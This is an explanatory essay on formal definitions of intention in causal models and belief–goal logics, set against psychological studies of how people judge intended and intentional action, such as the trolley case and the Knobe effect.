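# Formal definitions of intention, ordinary intuitions, and the dependence of verdicts on the model

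## What intention is, and what it means to define it in a model

An agent's intentions are, roughly, what it plans to do and what it acts to bring about. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long relied on the notion, because an intended harm often seems worse than the same harm caused as a side effect. More recently, computer scientists have tried to define intention exactly, some using logics of belief and goals and others using mathematical models of cause and effect. They test their definitions on examples, and a common one is a runaway trolley.

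A trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. Its driver steers onto a side track where one man stands, knowing that the man will die. The five live and the man dies. Did the driver intend the man's death?

Many people find it clear that he did not intend the man's death, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot told an early version of the story, with a tram, and compared its driver to a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. In both cases, one man dies and five are saved. But if the man on the track survives by clinging to a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver does not then climb down and kill him with a crowbar. If the judge's victim proves hard to hang, the judge has to kill him some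 other way, because he can stop the riot only if the man dies.

Foot wrote that, in the strict sense of the word, people intend both their ends and their means, including means they regret. An *intended outcome* is an outcome the agent acted in order to bring about, as an end or as a means. A *side effect* is an outcome the agent foresaw but did not act in order to bring about. The execution is an intended outcome of the judge's action, and the death on the side track is a side effect of the driver's.

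Whether an outcome is intended or only foreseen does not depend on how certain it is or how guilty the person is. In Foot's example, anyone on the track the driver enters is certain to die, yet the death is a side effect. Foot also recalled merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and imagined unemployed gravediggers passing on the same oil to get orders for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths, while the merchants only foresee them, because their profit does not depend on anyone dying. Yet morality and law would treat both groups as murderers. So whether someone intended an outcome is a separate question from how much blame they deserve for it, though the answer to the first often bears on the second.

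### Three forms of intention

The trolley question concerns only one use of the word "intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three. The first is intention for the future, as when a writer intends to finish an article by the end of the month but may not have begun it. The second is the intention with which someone acts, such as the writer's intention, while typing, to produce an opening sentence. The third is intentional action, as when the writer types these words intentionally rather than by accident.

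Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern discussion, thought it "implausible to say that the word is equivocal" across these three cases, in the way that "bank" is. She argued that people who are tempted to speak of different senses of a word that plainly has one probably do not understand the concept very well. Philosophers have since put much of their effort into finding what unites the three forms, and they still disagree about which form, if any, explains the others.

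A single act can also involve one form of intention without another. A man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for the pay. According to the encyclopedia's entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted to harm them. Someone who accepts this could say that the driver killed the man on the side track intentionally but did not intend his death. A judgement about whether someone did something "intentionally" is therefore unreliable evidence for or against a definition of what someone intended.

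Formal definitions divide along similar lines. The logical tradition begins with Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who in 1990 built a logic with operators for belief and goals. They defined intention as "choice with commitment", a phrase that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats. This is mainly intention for the future, meaning a goal that the agent has chosen and sticks to over time. Such intention is subject to norms that desire is not. Someone who knows that two things exclude each other cannot rationally intend both, as *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out, but can rationally want both.

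Definitions in causal models mostly concern the intention with which an agent acts. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, explicitly limit themselves to this form of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give two definitions. One covers whether an agent intended an action rather than doing it by accident, so it concerns intentional action. The other covers whether the agent intended a particular outcome in acting, and it applies to the driver.

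In *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, the psychologists Quillien and German (2021) also deal with intentional action, but they describe how people think about it. They propose that people judge an agent to have done something intentionally to the extent that whether it happened depended causally on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen.

No single definition of intention is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes consensus as an open problem and cites a standard textbook on multi-agent systems in which Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt at a formal definition "the road to hell".

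### A causal model of the trolley

A causal model starts from a list of variables. Each variable stands for a feature of a situation that could vary, with a number for each way it could be. For the trolley, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner put the agent at a switchboard with a lever instead of in the driver's cab, and use three variables. *A* is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. *O*₁ is 1 if the five die and 0 if they survive. *O*₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies and 0 if he survives.

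Next come the equations, which describe how some variables depend on others:

*O*₁ = 1 − *A*

*O*₂ = *A*

The first means that the five die if the agent leaves the lever alone. The second means that the one man dies if the agent pulls it. No equation here determines *A*; factors outside the model determine which action the agent takes. Once *A* has a value, the equations determine who dies, which is the man if *A* = 1 and the five if *A* = 0.

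These equations run in one direction only. In algebra, *O*₂ = *A* and *A* = *O*₂ are equivalent, but in a causal model the second would mean that the man's death moves the lever. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* explains this asymmetry through *interventions*. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly, discard the equation that normally determines it, and keep the other equations. Suppose the agent pulls the lever and we intervene to set *O*₂ to 0, as if someone had lifted the man off the side track in time. The lever stays where it was, and since *O*₁ = 1 − *A* still holds, the five live as well. Interventions thus give an exact meaning to claims about what would have happened if something had been different, and every causal definition of intention depends on such claims.

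Nothing in the model so far represents intention. The rescue of the five and the death of the one are both effects of pulling the lever, and the equations do not distinguish between them. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, make the same observation about smoking, which causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. An ordinary causal model can represent both effects, but it cannot express that people smoke for the pleasure and not for the tar. Compagno and Zennaro add a new kind of intervention to express this difference, which is that smokers would stop if smoking gave no pleasure but would carry on if it left no tar.

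Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the agent's preferences and beliefs instead. They represent preferences as a *utility*, a number for each complete way things could turn out, with higher numbers for what the agent likes better. Suppose the agent counts each death as −1 and cares about nothing else. Then pulling the lever has a utility of −1, and not pulling it, −5.

Beliefs take the form of probabilities, because an agent may not know which equations are the right ones. Perhaps the agent gives one chance in five to a model in which the man finds a foothold and survives whatever happens to the lever (*O*₂ = 0), and four chances in five to the original one (*O*₂ = *A*). The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. For pulling the lever it is

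0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8,

while leaving the lever alone still comes to −5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume an agent who picks an action with the highest expected utility, so this one pulls. They call the whole package, probabilities over causal models together with utilities over outcomes, the agent's *epistemic state*.

With these parts in place, one can answer the question about the driver by calculation. Their rough idea is that an agent who performs an action intends an outcome if the agent would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. To apply this, one fixes an outcome by intervention, so that the lever can no longer affect it, and checks whether the agent would still pull the lever. The table returns to the simpler case of an agent who is certain of the original equations.

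| Outcome set by intervention | Utility of pulling | Utility of not pulling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −5 | Pull |
| The five live either way (*O*₁ = 0) | −1 | 0 | Do not pull |
| The man dies either way (*O*₂ = 1) | −1 | −6 | Pull |
| The man lives either way (*O*₂ = 0) | 0 | −5 | Pull |

If the five were safe anyway, the agent would have no reason to pull the lever, so their survival is an intended outcome. The agent would make the same choice whether the man's death or his survival were fixed, so his death is a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach this verdict without any particular numbers, assuming only that the agent prefers fewer deaths to more. The last row of the table roughly matches Foot's example of the man who finds a foothold, in which he survives and the agent has no cause to regret it.

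### A definition laid down but defended by examples

The calculation agrees with what many people say about the trolley. How much that agreement matters depends on what kind of definition this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions from stipulative ones. A descriptive definition reports what a word already means, and a lack of fit with existing usage is an objection to it. A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning from now on, with no promise that anybody used it that way before. If someone announces that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, nobody can reply that raimexes are not really like that. (An explication lies in between: it keeps the central uses of an existing word and stipulates the rest.)

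The formal definitions of intention look like stipulations. They set out conditions, and whether an agent intends an outcome is then a matter of calculation. A reader who objects that this is not what "intend" means has not found a mistake in the calculation. There is some justification for stipulating a meaning, because established usage is divided. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) reports that lawyers have a notion of oblique intent, under which the extremely likely results of an intended act also count as intended. The driver would then have intended the man's death. Foot, who took the term "oblique intention" from Jeremy Bentham, remarked that it does not matter whether one uses the word "intention" for both kinds of case, as long as one keeps the distinction.

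Yet the formal definitions are defended by appeal to ordinary intuitions, not as stipulations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner claim that theirs "give insight into commonsense intuitions" about puzzling cases and capture much of the "natural language usage" of the word "intends". They also complicate the rough idea above considerably because it gives unwelcome answers about certain examples. Ward and colleagues say that their definition "captures the intuitive notion of intent", and object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's could count an agent as intending an outcome the agent does not believe it can influence. These arguments would be irrelevant if the definitions merely stipulated how to use a word. If the definitions describe what people mean by it, the examples are evidence, and a bad enough mismatch should lead us to reject a definition.

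The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because a definition of this sort does not apply directly to a story told in words. Someone first has to turn the story into variables, equations, probabilities and utilities, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention is "very much model dependent". Their example is a loop version of the trolley case, in which hitting the man stops the trolley. Whether his death counts as intended depends on whether the model has separate variables for the hit and the death.

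This weakens the test by examples, whether or not the verdict matches intuition. A match may be due to the modeller's choices as much as to the definition, particularly if the modeller knew which answer was wanted. If the verdict doesn't match, the definition's defenders can blame the model and build another. McDonald describes a similar difficulty in work on causation, where two models that both seem fit to represent a situation can give conflicting verdicts about what caused what. Philosophers of causation try to say in advance which models are *apt*, meaning that they represent the situation well enough to be trusted on the question. A definition of intention seems to need a similar standard before its successes with examples can count for much.

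Applying a definition of intention to a real agent is also difficult because the agent's model is not given. Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on, but they accept that for complex or disputed systems one would have to model what the agent believes instead. To model the driver, one has to decide what he thought would happen on each track, which other actions he had in mind, and how much he minded each death. These decisions are inputs to the calculation, and changing them can turn a side effect into an intended outcome.

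## What people ordinarily count as intended

A *folk intuition* is an ordinary speaker's judgement about whether someone in a described case intended something. Philosophers and legal scholars long relied on their own intuitions, and Malle and Nelson (2003) complain in *Judging Mens Rea* that this makes debates about intention hard to settle. Psychologists have since collected other people's judgements, usually by telling them a short story and asking a question or two. People agree considerably, but luck, morality and the choice between the words "intention" and "intentionally" all affect their answers.

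### Desire, belief, intention, awareness and skill

In 1997 the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a set of studies on what people mean by "intentionally". They first tested whether people share a concept of intentional action. Participants read descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated how intentional each one was, from 0 to 7. About half first read a definition under which a person acts intentionally if she has a reason for what she does and chooses to do it. According to Malle and Nelson, the definition did not affect how much people agreed. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average (1 would be a perfect match), and one person's ratings correlated at 0.80 on average with those of the rest of the group.

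Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated this study twice in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, with 46 participants and then 817. Both times, they again found high agreement and no sign that the definition mattered. Average ratings were somewhat higher when participants judged from the actor's perspective than from an observer's.

High agreement on a scale can hide hard cases, because people may agree that a behaviour belongs in the middle. When Malle and Knobe asked for a yes or no, 13 of the 20 behaviours got a clear answer. On the other seven, the share of people who called the behaviour intentional ranged from 27% to 63%. So for about a third of these behaviours, people had no settled intuition that a definition could match.

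Malle and Knobe next asked 159 undergraduates what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty offered only synonyms, such as "on purpose". The others mostly mentioned one or more of four things, though nobody mentioned all four: an intention to perform the act (51%), beliefs about the act or its consequences (39%), a desire for an outcome (27%) and awareness of what one is doing (23%).

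Nobody mentioned skill either, though it strongly affected people's judgments. In a story that 141 students read, a novice at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, then tries again and misses badly. Most students (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16% said he hit it intentionally the first time. When the novice hit it twice in a row, the figure rose to 55%.

A further study asked 132 students about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. The experimenters separately varied whether David wanted to go (desire), whether he knew that tails meant going (belief), and whether he had learned to control how a coin lands (skill). When David had both the desire and the belief, 81% said he tried to get tails, compared with 21% when he had only the desire and 31% when he had only the belief. But trying was not enough for most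 students to say he did it intentionally. When David also had the skill, 76% said he made the coin land on tails intentionally, compared with 3% when he had the desire and belief without the skill.

Malle and Knobe concluded that the folk concept of intentional action has five components. A desire for an outcome and a belief that some action will lead to it produce an intention, and the agent acts intentionally if she carries out that intention with skill and awareness. On this model nobody can bring about a side effect intentionally, because the agent has no desire for it. Malle and Knobe accepted that consequence at the time, but Knobe soon decided that they had been too hasty.

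### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each person one of two stories. In the harm story, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The help story is the same except that "help" replaces "harm" and "and" replaces a "but", so the environment benefits.

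Most readers of the harm story (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the help story said that he helped it intentionally.

In both stories, the chairman acts for the profit and foresees the effect on the environment as a side effect. He is equally indifferent to it in both, so a definition based only on an agent's beliefs and preferences has no obvious way to distinguish the two stories.

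To check that the result was not specific to companies and pollution, Knobe told another 42 people about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking it. When the order moved soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved soldiers out of the line of fire, 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants assigned a lot of blame for the harms (an average of 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and very little praise for the benefits (1.4).

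The asymmetry has replicated well. Quillien and German found it among 198 people recruited online, who rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the harm or help was intentional. The average was 7.26 for harm and 3.06 for help. According to *Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011), follow-up studies have found it in children as young as four and in other languages and cultures. The five components had less cross-cultural support. In 2003 Malle and Nelson acknowledged that nobody had compared such models across cultures, and mentioned unpublished data in which Chinese respondents ranked socially agreeable acts as less intentional than Americans did.

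### Blame, wording or the concept itself

One way to defend the five-component model is to treat the answers about the chairman as mistakes. People blame someone more for an intentional harm than for an accidental one, so a person who is already angry with someone has a motive to call the harm intentional. Malle and Nelson compare this to a quarrelling couple, each convinced that everything the other does is deliberate and malicious. They suggest that anger may lead people to assume a desire or a skill without evidence.

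The blame ratings fit this explanation, since people who assigned more praise or blame were also more likely to call the side effect intentional (the correlation was 0.53). But the ratings would fit equally well if people blamed the chairman because they thought he acted intentionally. In another case, blame was not enough to make most people call a killing intentional. In the English case *Hyam v. DPP*, a woman poured petrol into another woman's letter box and set fire to the house, killing two children. She said that she had meant only to frighten their mother and never thought that anyone could be killed. Twenty groups of undergraduates discussed a version of the case, and 16 concluded that she had not killed the children intentionally. Her act was surely more blameworthy than the chairman's. But unlike him, she said she had not foreseen the harm, and discussing the case may have reduced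 the students' anger.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed another explanation, based on what people convey by their answers. Saying that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally seems to excuse him. People may answer "yes" only to avoid giving that impression, whatever their concept of intentional action is.

Knobe, in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, tested this without using the word "intentionally". Philosophers widely accept that only intentional actions are done "in order to" achieve something. For example, a man who trips on his way to the refrigerator has not tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment in order to increase profits, on a scale from −3 ("sounds wrong") to +3 ("sounds right"). The average was +0.6 for "harmed" and −1 for "helped".

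This counts against the idea that the asymmetry comes only from what "not intentionally" implies. Still, +0.6 is close to the middle of the scale, so people only weakly endorsed the sentence about harm. The experiment also doesn't rule out a bias from blame, because anger at the chairman could make that sentence sound better too.

Knobe came to think that the asymmetry is part of people's concept of intentional action. *Intentional Action in Folk Psychology* (Knobe, 2003) rules out several alternatives and argues that evaluation plays some role in that concept. In a later version, which Quillien and German summarise, an outcome counts as intentional if the agent's attitude to it is favourable enough, and moral considerations affect how favourable it must be. Indifference would then be enough to make a harm intentional, but not a benefit.

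Others doubt that morality explains these judgments. Edouard Machery noted that people say a customer who pays a dollar extra for a larger drink pays the extra dollar intentionally, although paying it was not the customer's goal. Machery argues that people see a side effect as intentional when it is a drawback the agent accepts to get a benefit. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski suggested that "intentionally" sometimes means that the agent had a motive to do the thing, and sometimes only that the agent knew it would happen. If so, people who disagree about the chairman may be interpreting the word differently.

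### An explanation from causal judgement

Quillien and German define "intentionally" in terms of causal dependence on the agent's attitude, without mentioning morality. They explain the asymmetry by proposing that morality affects how people judge causes.

When lightning starts a forest fire, people name the lightning as the cause and ignore the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both. Quillien and German adopt a theory that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone differently, and that they more readily imagine alternatives that are normal. People can therefore imagine the forest without lightning more easily than the air without oxygen. "Normal" also covers what people ought to do, so readers of the chairman story tend to imagine a chairman who cares about the environment as he should. The table shows what happens in each story if he does.

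| Story | Chairman who does not care | Chairman who cares |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Approves the programme; the environment suffers | Rejects the programme; no harm |
| Help | Approves the programme; the environment benefits | Approves the programme; the environment benefits |

Changing the chairman's attitude prevents the harm but doesn't affect the benefit, so only the harm seems to depend on his attitude. Quillien and German asked their 198 participants whether the chairman's not caring caused the outcome. The average answer was 7.23 out of 9 for the harm and 4.42 for the help, similar to the ratings for "intentionally".

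In ordinary cases too, people tend to rate an event as more intentional the more they think it depended on the person wanting it. Quillien and German gave 195 people 19 statements about a woman called Anne, such as that she was sweating or that she was stealing a pound of peaches. Half rated how intentional each event was, and half rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings for the statements had a correlation of 0.96.

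This alone doesn't show that causal judgements come first. Quillien and German acknowledge that other researchers have found similar asymmetries in many judgements, including whether an agent *knew* about a side effect, so they looked for a prediction that rival theories would not make. Their 133 participants read about a two-man committee that decides on a professor's request for computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. When the request needed both votes, participants rated Mr B as giving the professor the computers more intentionally than Mr A (5.67 against 5.22 out of 7). When one vote was enough, they rated him lower (4.83 against 5.39).

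Theories of causal judgement predict this reversal, which counts against the view that breaking a norm always makes an act seem more intentional. But the differences are only about half a point, and Mr B broke a habit rather than a moral rule, so blame could still partly explain people's judgements about the chairman.

The account also needs a restriction on how the attitude causes the outcome. In another study, 263 people read about an office where brain chips control the air conditioning. When the employees had to make a request in their heads, participants gave almost the same ratings for whether they caused the cooler air and whether they caused it intentionally (5.22 and 5.26 out of 7). When the chip detected what the employees wanted without a request, the ratings were 4.64 and 3.15. People seem to require that the attitude cause the outcome through a decision.

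Belief matters less than the five-component model suggests. Quillien and German told 66 people stories in which an agent succeeds against his expectations, such as a bowler who thinks the pins are made of heavy metal but knocks them all down. On average, participants gave a rating of 2.24 out of 7 for the agent's belief that he would succeed, but 4.64 for the intentionality of the act.

### Luck and the means to an end

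In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien has since applied the account to lucky successes like the novice's dart. The novice wanted to hit the triple 20, but if his throw had been slightly different, he would have missed despite wanting it just as much. His desire was only a weak cause of the hit, so people hesitate to call the hit intentional.

In one of Quillien's experiments, with 673 participants across several conditions, Joan pulls a lever that fires an arrow down one of ten paths at random. She hopes to kill Bill, who is standing on path eight. The arrow goes down path eight and kills him. Participants largely agreed that Joan killed Bill intentionally (6.01 out of 7) but not that she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight (2.62).

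This is surprising if we expect people to treat means like ends, because the arrow could reach Bill only by path eight. Quillien's explanation is that Joan would not have pulled the lever if she had not wanted Bill dead. If she had merely wanted the arrow to take some other path, she would still have pulled it, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. Participants' causal ratings showed the same gap (5.39 against 2.68). In a harmless version, where a game-show contestant needs a green ball to win a car, people rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the ball (2.70 against 2.20). Their causal ratings for the two were nearly equal, so something other than causal judgement must explain the difference in intentionality ratings.

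Quillien also compared the causal account with two rivals. According to the first, people call a success intentional when the agent knows how to achieve it. According to the second, they do so when the agent's action made it more likely. In all three main experiments, causal ratings predicted ratings of intentionality better than ratings of know-how or increased probability did.

The last experiment, with 142 participants, concerned a gumball machine. A girl wants a green gumball and presses the button for the container that is mostly green. The machine either works properly or malfunctions and draws from the container that is mostly purple, but she gets a green gumball in both cases. Participants rated her getting it as more intentional when the machine worked properly (4.65 against 3.14 out of 7, averaged over versions in which she did and did not know what the buttons did). The difference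 was larger when she knew what the buttons did. The girl's beliefs and desires are the same whether or not the machine malfunctions, so what people call intentional depends partly on what happens after the agent has acted.

### Intentionally, but without the intention

The novice plainly intended to hit the triple 20, whether or not he hit it intentionally. When people assign blame, they also distinguish intending to do something from doing it intentionally. Malle and Nelson describe an experiment in which 72 students read about an office worker who plans to annoy a colleague with a phone call at six in the morning. In one version she calls him. In the other she dials her mother's number, and a switchboard error connects her to the colleague. Students blamed her far more for the deliberate call than for the accidental one (5.7 against 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 7). They blamed her about equally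 in both versions for having intended to call him (5.3 and 4.9).

Knobe gave 63 people in a Manhattan park either the harm story or the help story about the chairman. He asked some whether the chairman acted "intentionally" and others whether it was his "intention" to harm or help the environment. The table gives the share who said yes.

| Question | Harm story | Help story |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
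| Was it his intention? | 29% | 0% |

Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but most deny that harming it was his intention. The groups were small (the 29% comes to about five people out of seventeen), so it is hard to tell whether any real asymmetry remains for "intention". In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra (2006) give a more general account, in which people's use of "intention" depends on what they believe about the agent's state of mind, while their use of "intentionally" depends at least partly on whether they think the behaviour good or bad.

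Another argument for the gap is philosophical and relies on neither surveys nor morality. Michael Bratman argues against what he calls "the Simple View", the claim that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but aiming at both gives her the best chance of hitting one. She hits the left-hand target, and does so intentionally. According to the Simple View, she intended to hit it. She was trying just as hard to hit the right-hand target, so she must have intended to hit that one too. She would then have intended two things that she knew could not both happen, which is irrational, yet there is nothing irrational about how she played.

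Bratman concludes that the player intended only to *try* for each target. Hugh McCann objected that this adds states that resemble intention, since Bratman has to say that the player aims at each target without intending to hit it. One could instead keep the Simple View and accept that conflicting intentions are sometimes reasonable. Bratman's argument therefore depends on how strictly intentions must be consistent. His case also separates acting intentionally from intending in a different way from the chairman case, because the player wants to hit the target, while the chairman has no wish to harm the environment.

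Malle and Nelson argue that in ordinary thought people intend their own actions and only desire the outcomes. On this view, the phrase "intended consequences" departs from ordinary usage, and "oblique intention" departs further, since few people would say that a dentist intends her patient's pain because she knows that the treatment will hurt. If they are right, a question such as "Did the driver intend the man's death?" is slightly unnatural, though people do answer questions about intention in experiments on moral dilemmas, such as Max Kleiman-Weiner's.

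### Intentions in machines

People also speak of intentions where there may be no mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's animation of moving triangles and circles, which viewers described in terms of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that relied on superficial cues, credited it with understanding and empathy. Large language models, which produce fluent text on almost any subject, prompt such descriptions much more strongly.

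Some evidence suggests that people apply the concept of intention to machines much as they do to humans. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention their own experiments, in which they found only small differences in how people ascribe intent to algorithms. They also cite a 2021 study by Markus Kneer in which lay people were comfortable calling an algorithm's behaviour deceptive. On the usual account, deceiving someone involves intending them to believe something false, so calling an algorithm deceptive seems to credit it with an intent.

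It is harder to establish whether people mean this literally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs and goals can help to predict it. Someone who says that a chess program intends to take the queen may only be predicting its next move, but could answer a survey question about its intentions the same way as someone who thinks the program has a mind. The grammar of the question may also influence the answer. Freire and colleagues point out that even a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the role of an agent.

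One finding suggests that when people attribute mental states to machines, it is sometimes more than a convenient way of talking. Nicolas Spatola and colleagues asked people to judge mental, human and spiritual interpretations of scenes with robots. Participants' animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have spirits, affected their answers. East Asian participants with these beliefs were more ready to attribute thought to robots, and Western participants with them were more ready to attribute emotion. If people were only using a shorthand to predict what robots will do, it would be surprising if their views about spirits mattered. But thought and emotion are broader than intention, and a participant who finds a mental interpretation plausible may still not believe that the robot literally intends anything.

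## Intention as a goal one sticks to: definitions in logic

Programmers who want a machine to make plans and keep to them need a more definite idea of intention than everyday talk about machines provides. Many took theirs from Michael Bratman, the philosopher behind the example of the two video games. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig explain in *BDI Logics* (2015) that Bratman's account starts from people's limited time to think. People can't work out the best course of action at every moment, so they settle some questions early and normally leave them settled.

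### What intentions do

Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled on Tuesday. On Bratman's account, her intention has three roles that a mere wish for better teeth need not have. It gives her problems to solve, such as how to get to the dentist. It rules out conflicting plans, such as being abroad that day. And it leads her to keep track of whether she has succeeded, so she books again if the dentist cancels.

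The patient also expects the filling to hurt, but the pain has none of these roles for her. She doesn't look for ways to make the drill hurt more, and if the filling turns out to be painless, she won't go back to the dentist to feel pain. She would also accept an injection to numb the tooth. The injection conflicts with her belief that the filling will hurt, but Bratman allows a new plan to conflict with a belief if adopting the plan would change the belief. So she intends the filling, and the pain is a side effect.

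Bratman's own example is a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes the school next to it will blow up too. According to *Intentions*, a book chapter by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, Bratman thought it would be both unusual and irrational for people to intend the side effects they expect, because this would distract them from their actual goals.

Bratman did not give a formal theory. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out to capture the three roles he gave intention in a logic, and to show how agents can avoid intending every side effect they foresee. Although Bratman had argued that intention cannot be reduced to belief and desire, they defined it in terms of belief, goals, time and action, which Meyer and colleagues call a surprising move.

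### Belief and goal as sets of worlds

In this logic, a *possible world* is a complete history, past and future. The agent does not know which world is the actual one, but its beliefs rule some out. The logic defines belief by what the remaining worlds have in common:

Bel(*p*): *p* is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes.

From these worlds the agent chooses some to aim for, and they define its goals:

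Goal(*p*): *p* is true in every world the agent has chosen.

The agent can only choose worlds that it thinks possible, so whatever it believes is also one of its goals, or Bel(*p*) → Goal(*p*). If the patient believes that it will rain on Tuesday, it rains on Tuesday in every world she has chosen, and rain is a "goal" of hers. Meyer and colleagues call this principle "somewhat counterintuitive". It is harmless as a stipulation about a technical term, so long as the definition of intention excludes goals like the rain.

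### From goals to intentions

The first filter is time. An *achievement goal* is a goal that the agent believes it has not yet reached. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

AGoal(*p*) = Goal(Later *p*) ∧ Bel(¬*p*)

"Later *p*" means that *p* is false now but will be true at some point. Under this definition, *p* comes true later in every world the agent has chosen, and the agent believes that *p* is false now.

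The second filter is commitment. With ∨ for "or", a *persistent goal* is

PGoal(*p*) = AGoal(*p*) ∧ Before(Bel(*p*) ∨ Bel(Never *p*), ¬Goal(Later *p*))

In words, the agent has the achievement goal and will not lose it before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes such an agent as "fanatically committed".

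An intention to perform an action is a special kind of persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the original formula, which in this notation is

Intend(*a*) = PGoal(Done(Bel(Happens *a*)?; *a*))

The question mark stands for a check that something is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". So the agent has a persistent goal of having believed that it was about to do *a* and then immediately having done it. This excludes doing *a* unawares. If the patient intends to ring the dentist's bell and leans on it by accident, she has rung the bell but has not carried out her intention.

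For an intended outcome the formula is longer:

Intend(*p*) = PGoal(∃*e* Done([Bel(∃*e′* Happens(*e′*; *p*?)) ∧ ¬Goal(¬Happens(*e*; *p*?))]?; *e*; *p*?))

Here ∃*e* means "there is some course of action *e*". The agent has a persistent goal of having done something that led to *p*. Just before acting, it must have believed that something it was going to do would lead to *p*, and its chosen worlds must have included at least one in which *p* came about in the way it actually did.

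The second condition excludes lucky accidents. For example, someone might plan to pull out a loose tooth after breakfast, but lose it when she bites into an apple. Just before the bite, she believed that something she was going to do would get rid of the tooth. But the apple did not remove the tooth in any of the worlds she had chosen, so she did not carry out her intention.

Meyer and colleagues use a simpler version, in which an agent intends *p* if *p* is a persistent goal and the agent believes that it will bring *p* about by some action of its own:

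Intend(*p*) = PGoal(*p*) ∧ Bel(Eventually ∃*e* Happens(*e*; *p*?))

Even this condition is too strict for a patient, because the dentist fills the tooth. David Sadek and Philippe Bretier proposed a weaker condition, under which the agent's action may lead someone else to act, so the patient can intend the filling.

### Why the pain becomes a goal

Let *f* stand for the filling and *h* for the pain it causes. The patient is in no pain now, and she is sure that the filling will hurt. The argument takes four steps:

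1. Goal(Later *f*). She gets the filling in every world she has chosen.
2. Bel(Later *f* → Later *h*). In every world she thinks possible, if she gets the filling, it hurts.
3. Goal(Later *f* → Later *h*). The worlds she has chosen are among those she thinks possible, so the same holds in them.
4. Goal(Later *h*). It follows from steps 1 and 3 that she feels the pain in every world she has chosen.

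She also believes she is not yet in pain, so the pain is an achievement goal, like the filling. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the "side effect or package deal problem" in their lecture slides.

Cohen and Levesque avoid this problem by requiring that an intended goal be persistent. Suppose that on Monday the patient learns that the dentist offers an injection that usually works. She now thinks a painless filling is possible, so some of the worlds she chooses contain one. She still has the goal of getting the filling, but the pain is no longer a goal. She dropped it without having felt the pain or concluded that she never would, so it was not a persistent goal, and she did not intend it.

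This works only if she becomes unsure about the pain. If she became certain that the filling would not hurt, she would have one of the two permitted reasons for dropping a persistent goal, the belief that it will never be achieved. The definition would then treat her like someone who had been committed to feeling pain and found that it was impossible.

The reply fails altogether if the patient's belief never changes. If nobody mentions an injection, she expects pain until she feels it, so she never drops the goal early and the pain is a persistent goal. She also believes she will cause the pain by going to the dentist, so by the simpler definition she intends it.

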